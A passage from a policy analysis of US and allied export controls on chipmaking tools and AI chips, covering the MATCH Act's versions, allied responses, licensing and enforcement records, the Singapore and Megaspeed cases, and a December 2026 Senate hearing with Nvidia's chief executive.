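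Standing permission to supply the Korean plants in China was also an inducement until Washington withdrew it. Seoul can't rely on the annual licences that replaced it when deciding whether to adopt its own controls. A more lasting bargain is also harder to reach because BIS, according to Benson and Linafelter, has lost experienced negotiators and cut back its staff's contact with foreign governments.

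| Inducement | Partner | Effect on the game | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence on military uses | Netherlands | Raises B | EUV licence lapsed in 2019 |
| Exemption from US tool rules | Japan, Netherlands | Removes a penalty | Dutch list expanded to match the US rule |
| Subsidies for US plants | TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix | Pays firms, not governments | Limits on expansion in China |
| Supplies for plants in China | South Korea | Lowers K while the permission lasts | Washington replaced it with annual licences |
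| Pax Silica membership | Japan, South Korea, Netherlands and others | None directly | Dutch signed while opposing the MATCH Act |

CNAS recommends that Washington tighten its own controls on AI chips as an inducement to partners, to show that American firms will bear some of the cost. This would cost the US Treasury little, but Nvidia would lose sales that it lobbied for months to be allowed to make. In the game, it would raise both B and p, which payments and penalties do not affect. The threat of unilateral American controls in the MATCH Act would work through P instead, and supplier states could face it while American chip sales to China remained legal.

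## Forcing alignment through the MATCH Act

A state that keeps selling chipmaking tools benefits when its rivals refuse to, unless someone penalizes it. The MATCH Act would require the United States to impose that penalty. It would set allies a deadline to align their export controls and apply American controls to the tools of any that missed it. The bill had not passed Congress by 8 December 2026, and its versions differ on points that could decide how much business ASML keeps in China.

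### The versions

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican congressman from Washington State, introduced the House bill, H.R. 8170, on 2 April 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) is dated 13 April and has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors. Later that month Baumgartner offered a rewritten House text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). In June Baumgartner proposed adding a third version to the annual defence bill through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which is the newest official text.

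| | Senate bill, April | House committee text, April | House amendment, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of equipment and factories due | 60 days after enactment | 90 days | 90 days |
| Allies' deadline | 150 days | 240 days | 240 days |
| One extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days | Up to 60 days |
| Policy on new equipment | Denial | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with no clear policy | Licence, with no clear policy |
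| What triggers US controls | Officials certify that diplomacy has failed | Officials do not certify that every ally matches | Officials do not certify that every ally matches |
| Expiry | None | Five years | Five years |

The House texts give allies more time than the Senate bill does, but they make it harder for an administration to avoid acting. Under both House texts, Commerce must act unless officials certify that every ally has matched the controls. Under the Senate bill, Commerce acts against an ally only after officials certify that they have exhausted diplomacy and that further delay would materially undermine national security. An administration that wanted to avoid a dispute with the Dutch government could say that talks were going well and never make that certification. It would miss a legal deadline, but the Senate bill sets no consequence for that. The House texts leave a smaller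 loophole, since officials could spare a country most of the American controls by not naming it as falling short.

These gaps matter because Congress is partly trying to push the administration. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes lawmakers taking the lead while the Trump administration has been reluctant to update chip controls and considered loosening them.

### From the list to certification

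Under the June procedure, the Commerce and State Departments, working with Defense and Energy, have 90 days from the day the bill becomes law to list "key chokepoint" equipment. These are tools and components that no country of concern makes in high volume and at comparable quality. The countries of concern are China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, plus any other arms-embargoed country that the State Department designates.

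The list must include everything in two American control entries for chipmaking and testing equipment, 3B001 and 3B002, and all immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, regardless of their overlay accuracy. Officials must also assess components such as DUV light sources, optics, lasers, and electrostatic chucks, which hold a wafer in place with electric charge. To leave one of these off the list, they must certify that the government has no information suggesting it belongs there.

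The Senate bill's minimum list is longer. It includes most of 3B993, the US export control entry for less advanced tools, and names the equipment that makes the vertical connections in HBM. It also defines how good a Chinese alternative must be for a tool to come off the list. Chinese makers would have to be capable of meeting 75 per cent of demand in the countries of concern with a tool that chipmakers elsewhere would be equally willing to use.

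Officials must also list key factories in countries of concern. Under the June text, the list covers plants that make advanced chips, restricted plants of SMIC, CXMT and the flash memory maker YMTC, and all Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment. Including the equipment makers would stop them from buying components from allied countries for their own machines. The Senate bill adds Huawei and Hua Hong by name, along with their joint ventures and research partners. Both texts exempt existing foreign-owned factories in China, such as Samsung's plant in Xi'an.

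Diplomacy begins immediately, before the lists exist. American officials must ask each allied supplier country for countrywide controls on the listed equipment, a presumption of denial on exports to the key factories of any item that American law covers or could cover, and a licence requirement for servicing at those factories. An allied supplier country is any country that produces listed equipment and is not a country of concern. Since the list includes components, Germany would probably count because of Zeiss's optics, and South Korea might too.

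After 240 days, officials either certify that all these countries have adopted the controls or others with "the same practical effect", or they name the countries that have not. None of the texts defines that phrase, so officials would have to judge whether each country's system qualifies. The Netherlands could probably meet this standard for lithography machines by continuing to require licences for every destination and refusing the Chinese orders.

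The Dutch government would find the controls on key factories harder to match, because it would also have to control ordinary goods, such as a standard pump going to SMIC. It has no end-user list for such goods, and the alternative, EU sanctions, needs the approval of all 27 member governments. The Netherlands could therefore fail the test because another member state objected, even if its own government were willing to act.

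The timetable would also leave allies little time to act. If the president signed the June text on 31 December 2026, the lists would be due on 31 March 2027 and the allies' deadline would fall on 28 August, giving them 150 days to act on the finished lists. The Senate bill would give them 90 days. The Dutch minister once extended his national list with a day's notice, but the last three updates of the EU's common list each took about 11 months.

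The commerce secretary can extend the June deadline once, by up to 60 days. To do so, the secretary must certify that the delay serves national security and that an ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards equivalent controls. The secretary must also report what officials have done to prevent stockpiling in the meantime.

### If an ally falls short

Commerce would then have to extend American controls to the ally's equipment. It could claim jurisdiction over the tools themselves or restrict the American components inside them. Restricting components would seriously affect ASML because its light sources come from California. Commerce could also withdraw the exemptions it gave Japan and the Netherlands in 2024.

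Servicing is legally harder to restrict, because a Dutch engineer repairing a Dutch machine in China may use nothing American. The June text suggests relying on General Prohibition 10, an existing rule that bars anyone from servicing, financing or moving an item they know is involved in a breach of US export law. That rule fits a smuggled machine, but ASML sold most of its machines in China lawfully, so Commerce would probably need a new argument to restrict servicing them.

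The June servicing clause also applies regardless of country, so if the Netherlands missed the deadline, a Japanese engineer could need an American licence to work in a key Chinese factory even though Japan had complied. Commerce would also have to write to the chief executives of allied toolmakers, setting out the new controls and the penalties for breaking them.

If an ally later adopts the controls, American officials may lift the US ones. They must restore the US controls within 60 days of finding that the ally has materially weakened its own, "including through licensing administration policies or practices". That wording, which the Senate bill lacks, would stop the Netherlands from keeping a strict rule on paper while quietly approving sales. To use the clause, officials would need to know which licences the Dutch were granting, so the June text requires them to explain to Congress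 how they will monitor the ally. No clause releases the allies if the United States weakens its own controls.

The table shows how the bill would affect the Chinese company that wanted an immersion machine, a standard pump and an engineer's visit. Its entries hold if the bill's controls are in force, whether the Dutch or the Americans apply them, and if the unlisted factory has no ties to a listed firm.

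| Delivery | Factory | Dutch law now | June House text | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion machine | Restricted | Licence, case by case | Presumption of denial | Denial |
| | Unlisted | Licence, case by case | Presumption of denial | Denial |
| Standard pump | Restricted | No licence | Presumption of denial or a ban | Denial or a ban |
| | Unlisted | No licence | No licence, unless officials list the pump | No licence, unless officials list the pump |
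| Engineer's visit to an immersion machine | Restricted | Only for know-how beyond basic repair | Licence | Denial |
| | Unlisted | Only for know-how beyond basic repair | Licence | Denial |

The June text does not specify how allies should decide on servicing licences. But the annual report it requires must certify that officials review them "under the same standard", apparently the presumption of denial that applies to exports. A Dutch official could argue that the bill allows routine repairs, and an American official could refuse to certify a country that approved them.

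This ambiguity could matter more than the ban on new machines, because Chinese factories already have plenty of immersion machines but need help to maintain them. The Senate's denial policy would threaten existing production, while the House text could leave it largely unaffected for several years.

### Into the defence bill

Lawmakers often attach other measures to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, because Congress passes one almost every year. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a press report republished by Republican Senator Banks's office, cited several sources who expected the MATCH Act to join the Senate's version. Two other bills were due to go with it, the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would write existing limits on sales of the most advanced chips into law. They were to enter through the manager's amendment,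 a package of changes that a bill's managers propose together.

The House passed its own defence bill that month. In late August three conservative groups wrote to House leaders demanding that the final law include all three measures (Chalfant 2026, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*). Their letter suggests that the House version lacked them. American Compass, one of the groups, notes that the AI OVERWATCH Act cleared its House committee by 42 votes to 2.

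By late November, lawmakers were negotiating whether and how to include the MATCH Act in the final bill. *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026) gives the allies' deadline as 150 days. That is the Senate's figure, so the negotiators may be working from the Senate's text, which is also stricter on servicing.

On 8 December the MATCH Act's prospects were uncertain. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, had said it was too broad and might not make it into the defence bill, which Congress aimed to pass by the end of the year, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). If the act is left out, its sponsors will have to introduce a new bill, because unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Gallego still expected enough support to keep restricting exports of advanced chip technology to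 China.

### How the allies and China have responded

The Dutch government has led the opposition. By 24 June, ministers had travelled to Washington twice in a short period to discuss the bill, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). In November the government formally rejected the bill, citing sovereignty and economic risk. Trade minister Sjoerdsma then told parliament that ASML might be unable to do any business in China, Quell reports.

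He may be right, depending on what officials put on the list. The bill doesn't automatically cover some of ASML's older machines, but these could also qualify as chokepoints because Chinese makers supply so few lithography machines.

In early December, the Dutch parliament wrote to Congress that the bill could undermine the technological lead it was meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced his own appeal to Congress, and Sjoerdsma arranged talks in Washington for 9 and 10 December.

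If the bill passes anyway, Sjoerdsma says, "our message to the US administration will be to not enforce it". A president who preferred to settle the matter with the Dutch would have room to delay. The June text applies an existing provision that shields export controls from most court challenges, so companies and advocacy groups could not easily sue Commerce for inaction. Officials may also submit their certifications to Congress confidentially. Lawmakers could still hold hearings or cut budgets.

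The EU has backed the Dutch. After a meeting of EU trade ministers, Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, argued that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation, not impose them on one another. Sjoerdsma has been talking with other European governments about a common response that could include countermeasures.

The EU could respond with its unused Anti-Coercion Instrument or its 1996 blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions. The EU extended the statute in 2018 to cover renewed US sanctions on Iran, but many large European companies left Iran anyway because they could not risk losing American business. ASML depends on American components as well as American customers, so a similar ban would put it in an even worse position than those companies.

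The public positions of Japan and South Korea are less clear. IO+ names Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron as firms that could suffer but reports no Japanese campaign like the Dutch one. The Japanese government has at least as much reason to object as the Dutch government, because Tokyo Electron depends on China. South Korea has been more immediately concerned with American licences for Korean plants in China, which the bill's countrywide controls would spare.

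Chinese state media have reported the Dutch objections at length, but the more serious threat is the Chinese decrees that penalise foreign companies for breaking contracts to comply with another country's sanctions. If Commerce ordered ASML to stop servicing a Chinese factory, the company could face American penalties for sending an engineer and Chinese penalties for refusing.

### Does a deadline solve the problem of moving first?

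FDD Action argues that the bill would put American and allied toolmakers on an equal footing. Current controls target particular companies, so Beijing can evade them through front companies. A common deadline would address allies' fear of being the first to refuse sales, since each would know that Washington intended to block the others' sales too.

The two-state game shows when that would be enough. The values are still 10 for security, 6 for lost sales and 5 for backfilling. Let e be the chance that Washington both imposes its controls on a state that holds out and makes them work. Let L be that state's extra loss from being under American controls instead of its own.

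- If its partner adopts the controls, a state gets 10 − 6 = 4 by adopting them too.
- If it holds out instead, it gets 5 when Washington does nothing and 4 − L when Washington blocks its sales, or 5 − e(1 + L) on average.
- Adopting is therefore better when e is above 1 ÷ (1 + L).
- If the partner holds out, adopting gives 10e − 6 on average and holding out gives e(4 − L), so adopting is better when e is above 6 ÷ (6 + L).

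| Extra cost of American control, L | Chance of enforcement needed if the partner adopts | Chance needed if the partner holds out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never strictly better to adopt | Never strictly better to adopt |
| 1 | 50% | 86% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 6 | 14% | 50% |

If L is zero, a state has no reason to act even when the threat is certain, because it loses the same sales whether it blocks them itself or Washington does. The deadline works only if allies dislike American control more than imposing their own.

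The Netherlands seems to value making its own licensing decisions. It adopted Washington's control on the NXT:1980 machines itself, which returned those decisions to The Hague. But a government might prefer to let the Americans take the blame if Beijing punished an ally less for sales that Washington had blocked.

The Dutch request for non-enforcement is relevant to e. Every sign that the administration might ignore the law makes waiting more attractive to both Japan and the Netherlands. The five-year expiry in the House texts could also make waiting more attractive to a government that thought it could hold out for most of that time.

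With a deadline, Chinese buyers also know when to finish their purchases. At the 2024 pace of about 90 immersion machines a year, China would receive about 37 during the Senate's 150 days, 59 during the House's 240 days and 74 if Commerce used the June extension in full. ASML may not have that many available, but Chinese factories would have good reason to ask for them. Both texts require officials to report steps against stockpiling only when they seek an extension, so neither forces allies to limit sales in the first months.

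### What coercion could cost

The Dutch decision on the NXT:1980 is the best evidence that pressure can work. The MATCH Act uses the same threat and exemption but would require much more. The Dutch would have to give up most of the discretion they kept in 2024 to license exports case by case.

In June 1982 the Reagan administration tried to force allies to follow its embargo on equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline by extending it to foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies. Britain and France ordered firms on their territory to honour their contracts, and the administration dropped the measure that November. European governments may have less room to resist now, because ASML would struggle to replace its American parts, while the pipeline's suppliers could ship much of what they had already built.

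Even so, Washington can block a shipment without Dutch help far more easily than it can police what happens afterwards. The Dutch trade ministry sees the sales contracts and licence applications, and ASML knows where its machines are and whether customers are still ordering parts for them. When American officials suspected this year that an EUV machine was operating in China, they asked ASML about it. Sjoerdsma would find it politically harder to volunteer such information to a government that had just overruled him, and the clause on reimposing controls depends on it.

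Coercion therefore looks most likely to work for new machines, because their American components give Washington leverage over the supplier. It looks less likely to work for servicing and ordinary parts, which involve many small decisions that American officials rarely see.

The Senate bill's introduction calls an agreement with positive incentives "the best and most sustainable path to alignment", but neither the bill nor the June text provides any money for incentives. The cheapest incentive may be to pass the AI OVERWATCH Act together with the MATCH Act, so that American companies would face firmer limits on chip sales to China while Dutch companies gave up tool sales.

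### What the bill leaves uncovered

The MATCH Act defines an allied supplier country by whether it produces chipmaking equipment, so it covers that layer of the supply chain thoroughly. Governments that matter mainly for other layers would face no deadline to align their controls.

The bill's largest omission is HBM. It would restrict the tools that CXMT needs to make HBM, but Seoul would not be asked to stop Samsung and SK Hynix from selling it to Chinese chip designers. Those sales would still depend on the December 2024 US rule, which Washington could relax without violating the MATCH Act. The bill leaves a similar gap in packaging. It could block tools for Chinese packaging lines, but TSMC's packaging service would remain under existing US rules, and an independent Chinese packaging house would not count as a key factory unless it also made advanced chips or chipmaking tools.

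The MATCH Act would only partly restrict chip design software. Key factories could not easily receive it, and neither could Huawei under the Senate bill, but most Chinese chip designers could keep buying it unless other rules stopped them. Restrictions on those sales could therefore still be bargained away, as the 2025 restrictions were after 40 days.

The bill exempts existing foreign-owned plants in China, but it is unclear from the June text whether new equipment in SK Hynix's empty hall in Dalian would count as part of an existing plant. Current American licences would still limit what the plants' owners could install.

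The bill does not cover finished AI chips or the routes used to ship them. Its deadline would apply to Malaysia and Singapore only if American officials decided that tool or component factories there made them allied supplier countries. Even then, the officials would be asking for controls on chipmaking equipment, and Nvidia servers could keep passing through both countries' ports under existing rules.

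## Licensing and enforcing consistently across states

Two governments can adopt the same control list and still let different goods through. One may approve an application that the other would refuse, overlook a false declaration that the other would investigate, or fine a firm where the other would imprison its managers. The MATCH Act relies on American officials to notice when an ally's licensing becomes too lenient. Outsiders have much less information. The table shows what seven governments generally publish about controlled chips, memory and chipmaking tools.

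| | Licensing decisions | Investigations | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Totals for all goods; details mainly through Congress | Charges, and an occasional statement on an open case | Settlements that name the firm and describe its conduct |
| Netherlands | Monthly list of dual-use licences, without most ASML sales | Little before a trial | Court judgments, without names |
| Japan | Control list and end-user list; no breakdown for chip tools | Police announcements of arrests | Export bans, warnings and court judgments |
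| South Korea | Overall totals; no breakdown for HBM or tools | Announcements by prosecutors and customs | Court outcomes, usually without names |
| Taiwan | Control list and end-user list; no approvals by buyer | Announcements by prosecutors | Court judgments |
| Singapore | No breakdown for AI hardware | Police and customs statements | Court charges and sentences |
| Malaysia | Its permit rule, but no figures for AI chips | Ministry statements | No known penalty over AI chips |

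### Licensing decisions

Public figures cannot show whether these governments treat similar license applications alike, because none of the seven regularly publishes outcomes broken down by both item and type of buyer.

The United States comes closest to disclosing its licensing decisions. BIS received about 38,000 licence applications in its 2023 financial year and refused about 2 per cent of them, according to figures that Reuters cited in 2025. But these figures cover all goods and destinations, and American law keeps individual applications confidential. More detailed figures usually come from Congress. In October 2021 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released figures showing that, over about five months, BIS had approved 113 licences worth $61 billion for suppliers to Huawei and 188 worth almost $42 billion for suppliers to SMIC. Both companies were on the Entity List. BIS had granted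 about nine in ten of the applications to supply SMIC, partly because its strictest policy applied only to items for the most advanced chips.

The Netherlands publishes a monthly list of dual-use licences with goods, destinations and values, but Reuters reported in January 2025 that the government had begun leaving out most of ASML's sales to China to protect commercial information. That reason is plausible, because the ministry expected only about 25 applications a year under its first two rules on chipmaking tools, so a single month's total could reveal one customer's order. But the omission removes the best public evidence of how strictly the Dutch apply their controls.

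Even a full set of approval rates could mislead, because firms don't apply when they expect a refusal. Suppose Chinese buyers place 100 orders for the same tool with firms in each of two states. Officials in the first state signal that they will refuse most sales, so firms submit only 10 applications, and officials approve 5. In the second, firms submit all 100 and officials approve 40. The first state's approval rate is 50 per cent and the second's is only 40 per cent, yet the second lets through eight times as many tools. Analysts therefore do better to look at what arrives in China, as the American Enterprise Institute did when it estimated ASML's immersion sales from customs and company data.

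Governments share some licensing decisions with one another that they don't publish. EU members record their refusals in a common database, and Wassenaar members notify one another of some of theirs. Taiwan is not a Wassenaar member, so it doesn't receive those notices. Officials also can't learn from refusals which applications other governments approved.

### Goods that only pass through

Logistics is the hardest layer to police, because many of the states along the route make none of the goods. Allen and Goldston cite an estimate by the consulting firm Accenture that the inputs to a typical chip may cross borders 70 times or more before the chip reaches a customer. A manufacturing state can check an export before it leaves the factory, but a transit state may have only a few hours, a sealed box and a shipping document to decide whether to open the box.

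Chips sold through Singapore often never enter the country. Nvidia recorded 22 per cent of one quarter's sales under Singapore, but less than 1 per cent of its revenue came from products physically delivered there, as Tan (2026) reports in *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case*. On those figures, more than 95 per cent of the sales recorded under Singapore were of goods delivered elsewhere. Many of those sales were probably legitimate, since multinational firms often buy through a regional office. Singapore's customs officers can't inspect a server that goes straight from a Taiwanese factory to a Malaysian data centre, although the police can examine the buyer's accounts.

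Legal duties also differ between countries. Singapore's law on strategic goods has followed lists agreed in the multilateral regimes, while the United States introduced its main AI chip controls alone. Singapore's prime minister said in November 2026 that the country does not enforce American export controls but does not want companies to use Singapore to get round them, according to Wong (2026), in *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. In practice, Singapore prosecutes people who lie to a supplier or to the authorities. Someone who moved the same servers without lying might have broken only American law.

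On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting, transshipping or moving high-performance American AI chips in transit would need a permit under its Strategic Trade Act 2010, with immediate effect. The ministry relied on a clause that requires firms to give at least 30 days' notice if they know or reasonably suspect that goods not on the national control list will be misused. It also said it was considering whether to add the chips to that list.

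Malaysia's rule gives its customs officers a legal reason to stop a shipment without citing American law. But the notice clause depends on what the exporter knows or suspects, which is hard for investigators to prove. The announcement also covered chips "of US origin", and TSMC makes most Nvidia chips in Taiwan, so a court might have to decide whether origin means where a chip is designed or where it is made.

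The most important later change was the November 2026 US licence requirement for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Commerce Department also warns that it may restrict exports to the United States from countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule, require more licences or downgrade their status in the American control system. The rule can therefore penalise a transit state for weak enforcement, even if the state's own law never prohibited the shipments.

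That month Malaysia was also running its own investigation of AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. No penalty is known to have resulted from the permit rule in its first 17 months.

Nobody knows how much hardware gets past export controls. In a June 2025 report, CNAS estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the evidence is mostly court cases, resale advertisements and interviews. The central estimate is about a sixth of the 800,000 AI processors that Huawei reportedly shipped in 2025.

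### Singapore's two cases

Singapore charged three men in February 2025 in its first prosecution over AI servers. Prosecutors allege the defendants deceived server suppliers by promising that the machines would stay with an approved customer. Officials said the servers went to Malaysia and might have contained Nvidia chips.

Prosecutors went on to charge four companies with false representation in July 2026, and a fifth person in mid-November. He faces 41 charges connected with 917 servers, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). Some of the defendants also face money-laundering charges. The police have blocked the sale of a house valued at about S$55 million and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts. There has been no verdict.

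In Singapore, fraud by false representation carries a maximum prison term of 20 years. Prosecutors have to prove that the defendant lied to a supplier, which requires evidence from the supplier, but they don't have to prove that the servers reached China. This may be why the charges include little about where the servers ended up, which is what American officials most want to know.

Singapore's other investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud-computing company and a large Nvidia customer. American officials investigated it too, so the case allows a more direct comparison. The American investigation dates to 2024, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). Commerce asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and American agents visited it with Singaporean officers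 and interviewed its chief executive.

*S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports that Singapore's police and customs had opened their own inquiry that February. The police found insufficient evidence that the chief executive had committed offences over suspected false declarations about servers. They warned her for giving inaccurate information that played down her role, and Singapore barred her from returning, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Inquiries into the company and six other people continue.

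Megaspeed says it cooperated with American inspections and has hired an American law firm to count its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). By 11 November 2026, neither country had reported charges against it.

On 23 November the Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed and six related firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List, citing a risk of diversion. Singapore has no equivalent power, and its prosecutors must prove a crime in court, whereas a US listing needs only reasonable cause. Even with this lower standard, the listing came 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed.

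### Cases and penalties

The table compares the main American cases involving chip hardware or technology with the closest cases elsewhere. None of the Dutch, South Korean and Japanese governments has publicised a penalty against a firm for selling AI chips or advanced chipmaking tools to China without a licence, so the table includes Dutch and South Korean cases about stolen know-how and a Japanese case about industrial dryers.

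| State | Firm or person | Conduct | First to act | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Seagate | Sold hard drives to Huawei, 2020–21 | US officials | $300 million, April 2023 |
| United States | Cadence | Sold design tools to a Chinese military university, 2015–21 | US officials | Guilty plea and over $140 million, July 2025 |
| United States | Applied Materials | Sent tools to SMIC through South Korea, 2021–22 | US officials | About $252 million, February 2026 |
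| United States, Taiwan | TSMC | Made dies that reached Huawei, discovered in 2024 | A private laboratory | No known penalty |
| United States, Singapore | Megaspeed | Suspected diversion of AI chips | US Commerce Department, 2024 | Move to Entity List, November 2026; no reported charges |
| Singapore | Four firms and five people | Alleged lies to server suppliers | Singapore police | Charges since February 2025; no verdict |
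| Netherlands | Former ASML engineer | Passed chipmaking files to Russia | Dutch investigators | Three years in prison, July 2025 |
| South Korea | Former Samsung manager | Passed memory technology to CXMT | South Korean investigators | Seven years in prison at first instance, February 2025 |
| Japan | Ohkawara Kakohki | Accused of exporting dryers without a licence | Tokyo police, 2020 | Charges dropped in 2021; damages of about ¥166 million against the authorities, May 2025 |

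The Applied Materials case shows how one shipment can fall under two governments. The company sent ion implanters, which embed charged atoms in a wafer, from Massachusetts to its South Korean subsidiary, which assembled them and shipped them to SMIC. BIS had put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020. It counted 56 shipments worth about $126 million and imposed the maximum legal penalty, twice their value. South Korea, which has no list that bars sales to SMIC, announced no case of its own and probably had no offence to prosecute.

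Cadence sold about $45 million of software and hardware to customers acting for the National University of Defense Technology, which designs military supercomputers. Employees in China knew who the real customer was. The university had been on the Entity List since 2015, but American investigators did not approach Cadence until 2021, so the screening failed for six years.

In October 2024 TechInsights, a private Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found a TSMC die in a Huawei AI processor and told TSMC. No government had detected it. TSMC informed the American and Taiwanese governments and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that denied doing business with Huawei. In January 2025 BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List and made chipmakers responsible for checking such orders. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, but no settlement appears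 to have followed.

A penalty's size matters less than how it compares with the profit and the chance of getting caught. A firm that cares only about money will avoid a sale if

chance of detection × penalty > profit on the sale

Applied Materials earns a gross margin of a little under 50 per cent, so its sales to SMIC would have brought in about $60 million before overheads. A penalty of $252 million deters such sales if the chance of detection is above roughly 24 per cent. Seagate paid a larger penalty, but on sales of about $1.1 billion. BIS put that penalty at more than twice Seagate's profit on the sales, so the chance of detection would have to be almost 50 per cent to deter them. By this measure, Seagate's penalty was about half as strong a deterrent as Applied Materials'.

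Delay weakens the deterrent further. American officials settled with Seagate 19 months after its last sale, with Applied Materials after more than three years and with Cadence after more than four. Meanwhile, a Chinese factory can install a tool and run it for years, and a fine does not get the tool back. The Dutch court convicted the former ASML engineer within a year of his arrest, but a case about one person's files is much simpler than one about a company's accounts.

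Allied penalties look heaviest in their prison terms. South Korea treats the theft of key chip technology as a serious offence, because doing so protects Samsung and SK Hynix as well as national security. American corporate settlements rarely send executives to prison, but prosecutors do pursue individual smugglers. In March 2026 they charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion of American servers to China.

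Japan's case went wrong because the police were too aggressive. They arrested three people from Ohkawara Kakohki over spray dryers that they believed needed an export licence. One died of cancer after courts refused him bail. Prosecutors dropped the charges shortly before the trial, and the Tokyo High Court later ruled that the investigation had been illegal. Japanese investigators now have reason to hesitate before bringing a case that depends on technical definitions, as almost every case about chipmaking tools would.

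The US government's summary of its enforcement is hard to check. The Commerce and Justice Departments count 17 defendants in six semiconductor smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. They also describe monetary penalties in export control cases as "an eighteen-fold increase over the Biden administration", but don't give the totals. Seagate alone paid $300 million under Biden, so an eighteen-fold rise in total penalties would mean more than $5.4 billion, over twenty times the Applied Materials settlement. The departments may be comparing averages or selected cases.

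### Staff and information

American enforcement leads the others partly because the United States has a specialised agency, BIS, with its own agents, but BIS is small for its task. Congress gave it about $191 million for 2025 and raised that to about $235 million for 2026, roughly a tenth of what Nvidia earned from licensed sales to China in a single quarter. CNAS found in 2025 that BIS had one export control officer covering Southeast Asia and Australia. BIS has since lost experienced staff, which has affected licensing too. Reuters reported in August 2025 that thousands of licence applications were stuck.

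The other six governments don't publish comparable staff numbers. Most also divide the work between a ministry that grants licences, customs officers who check shipments, and police or prosecutors who bring cases. Allen and Goldston treat legal authority, enforcement capacity and willingness to act as separate conditions for effective controls. A government with the right law but too few engineers to read a technical description may approve a shipment it would otherwise have refused.

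Agencies within one government also interfere with each other's work. Commerce paused its Megaspeed inquiry after a request from the Justice Department, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). Prosecutors often request such pauses to keep a parallel inquiry from exposing their evidence, but a pause can delay the civil measures that would stop further sales. Responsibility for the rules has shifted too. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule and directed its release. BIS still has to issue licenses under the rule and enforce it.

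Information flows worse between countries. Singapore asked Washington for help in its Megaspeed inquiry, and its prime minister said that "not all of it was forthcoming". The two governments are still trying to establish who used the chips that Megaspeed bought and to verify the documents. Singapore can enter the premises and question company officers, while American agents can demand Nvidia's sales records and may have intelligence that they don't want to disclose in a foreign court. CoCom had the same weakness when Toshiba Machine deceived Japan's trade ministry, and governments have not since created a joint body to investigate export control violations.

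Singapore now wants an arrangement that would let the United States do its own enforcement there. Singapore would not have to enforce foreign law, and the United States would have direct access. But a finding by American agents would lead to an American penalty, and Singapore's courts could act only if local investigators had gathered usable evidence of a local offence.

### The Senate hearing

On 3 December 2026 the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls, questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He told senators that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China.

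Huang was also defending Nvidia's earlier statements that it had found no evidence of diversion. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of misleading investors and the public. He replied that he had believed Megaspeed was not diverting chips. But he said Nvidia had cut the company off after inspecting its data centres, because staff had the impression that Megaspeed did not want them to see some of the boxes. Commerce had asked for Nvidia's sales records a month before the cut-off, so the inspections may not have been the only reason.

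Senators also asked about Huang's relationship with Megaspeed's former chief executive, whom some American officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. The Chinese government denies that she is a spy, and Huang said he had never given her confidential information.

In his opening statement, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, named remote access from Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand as a problem alongside smuggling (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Warren asked why the government had allowed Huang to put sales ahead of security. The committee has authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

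The hearing dealt almost entirely with American conduct, though the suspected diversion took place in Southeast Asia. Congress can compel Nvidia to hand over records, but not a Malaysian warehouse or a Singaporean bank. It is therefore considering a requirement that the chips transmit more information about themselves.

### Tracking chips after the sale

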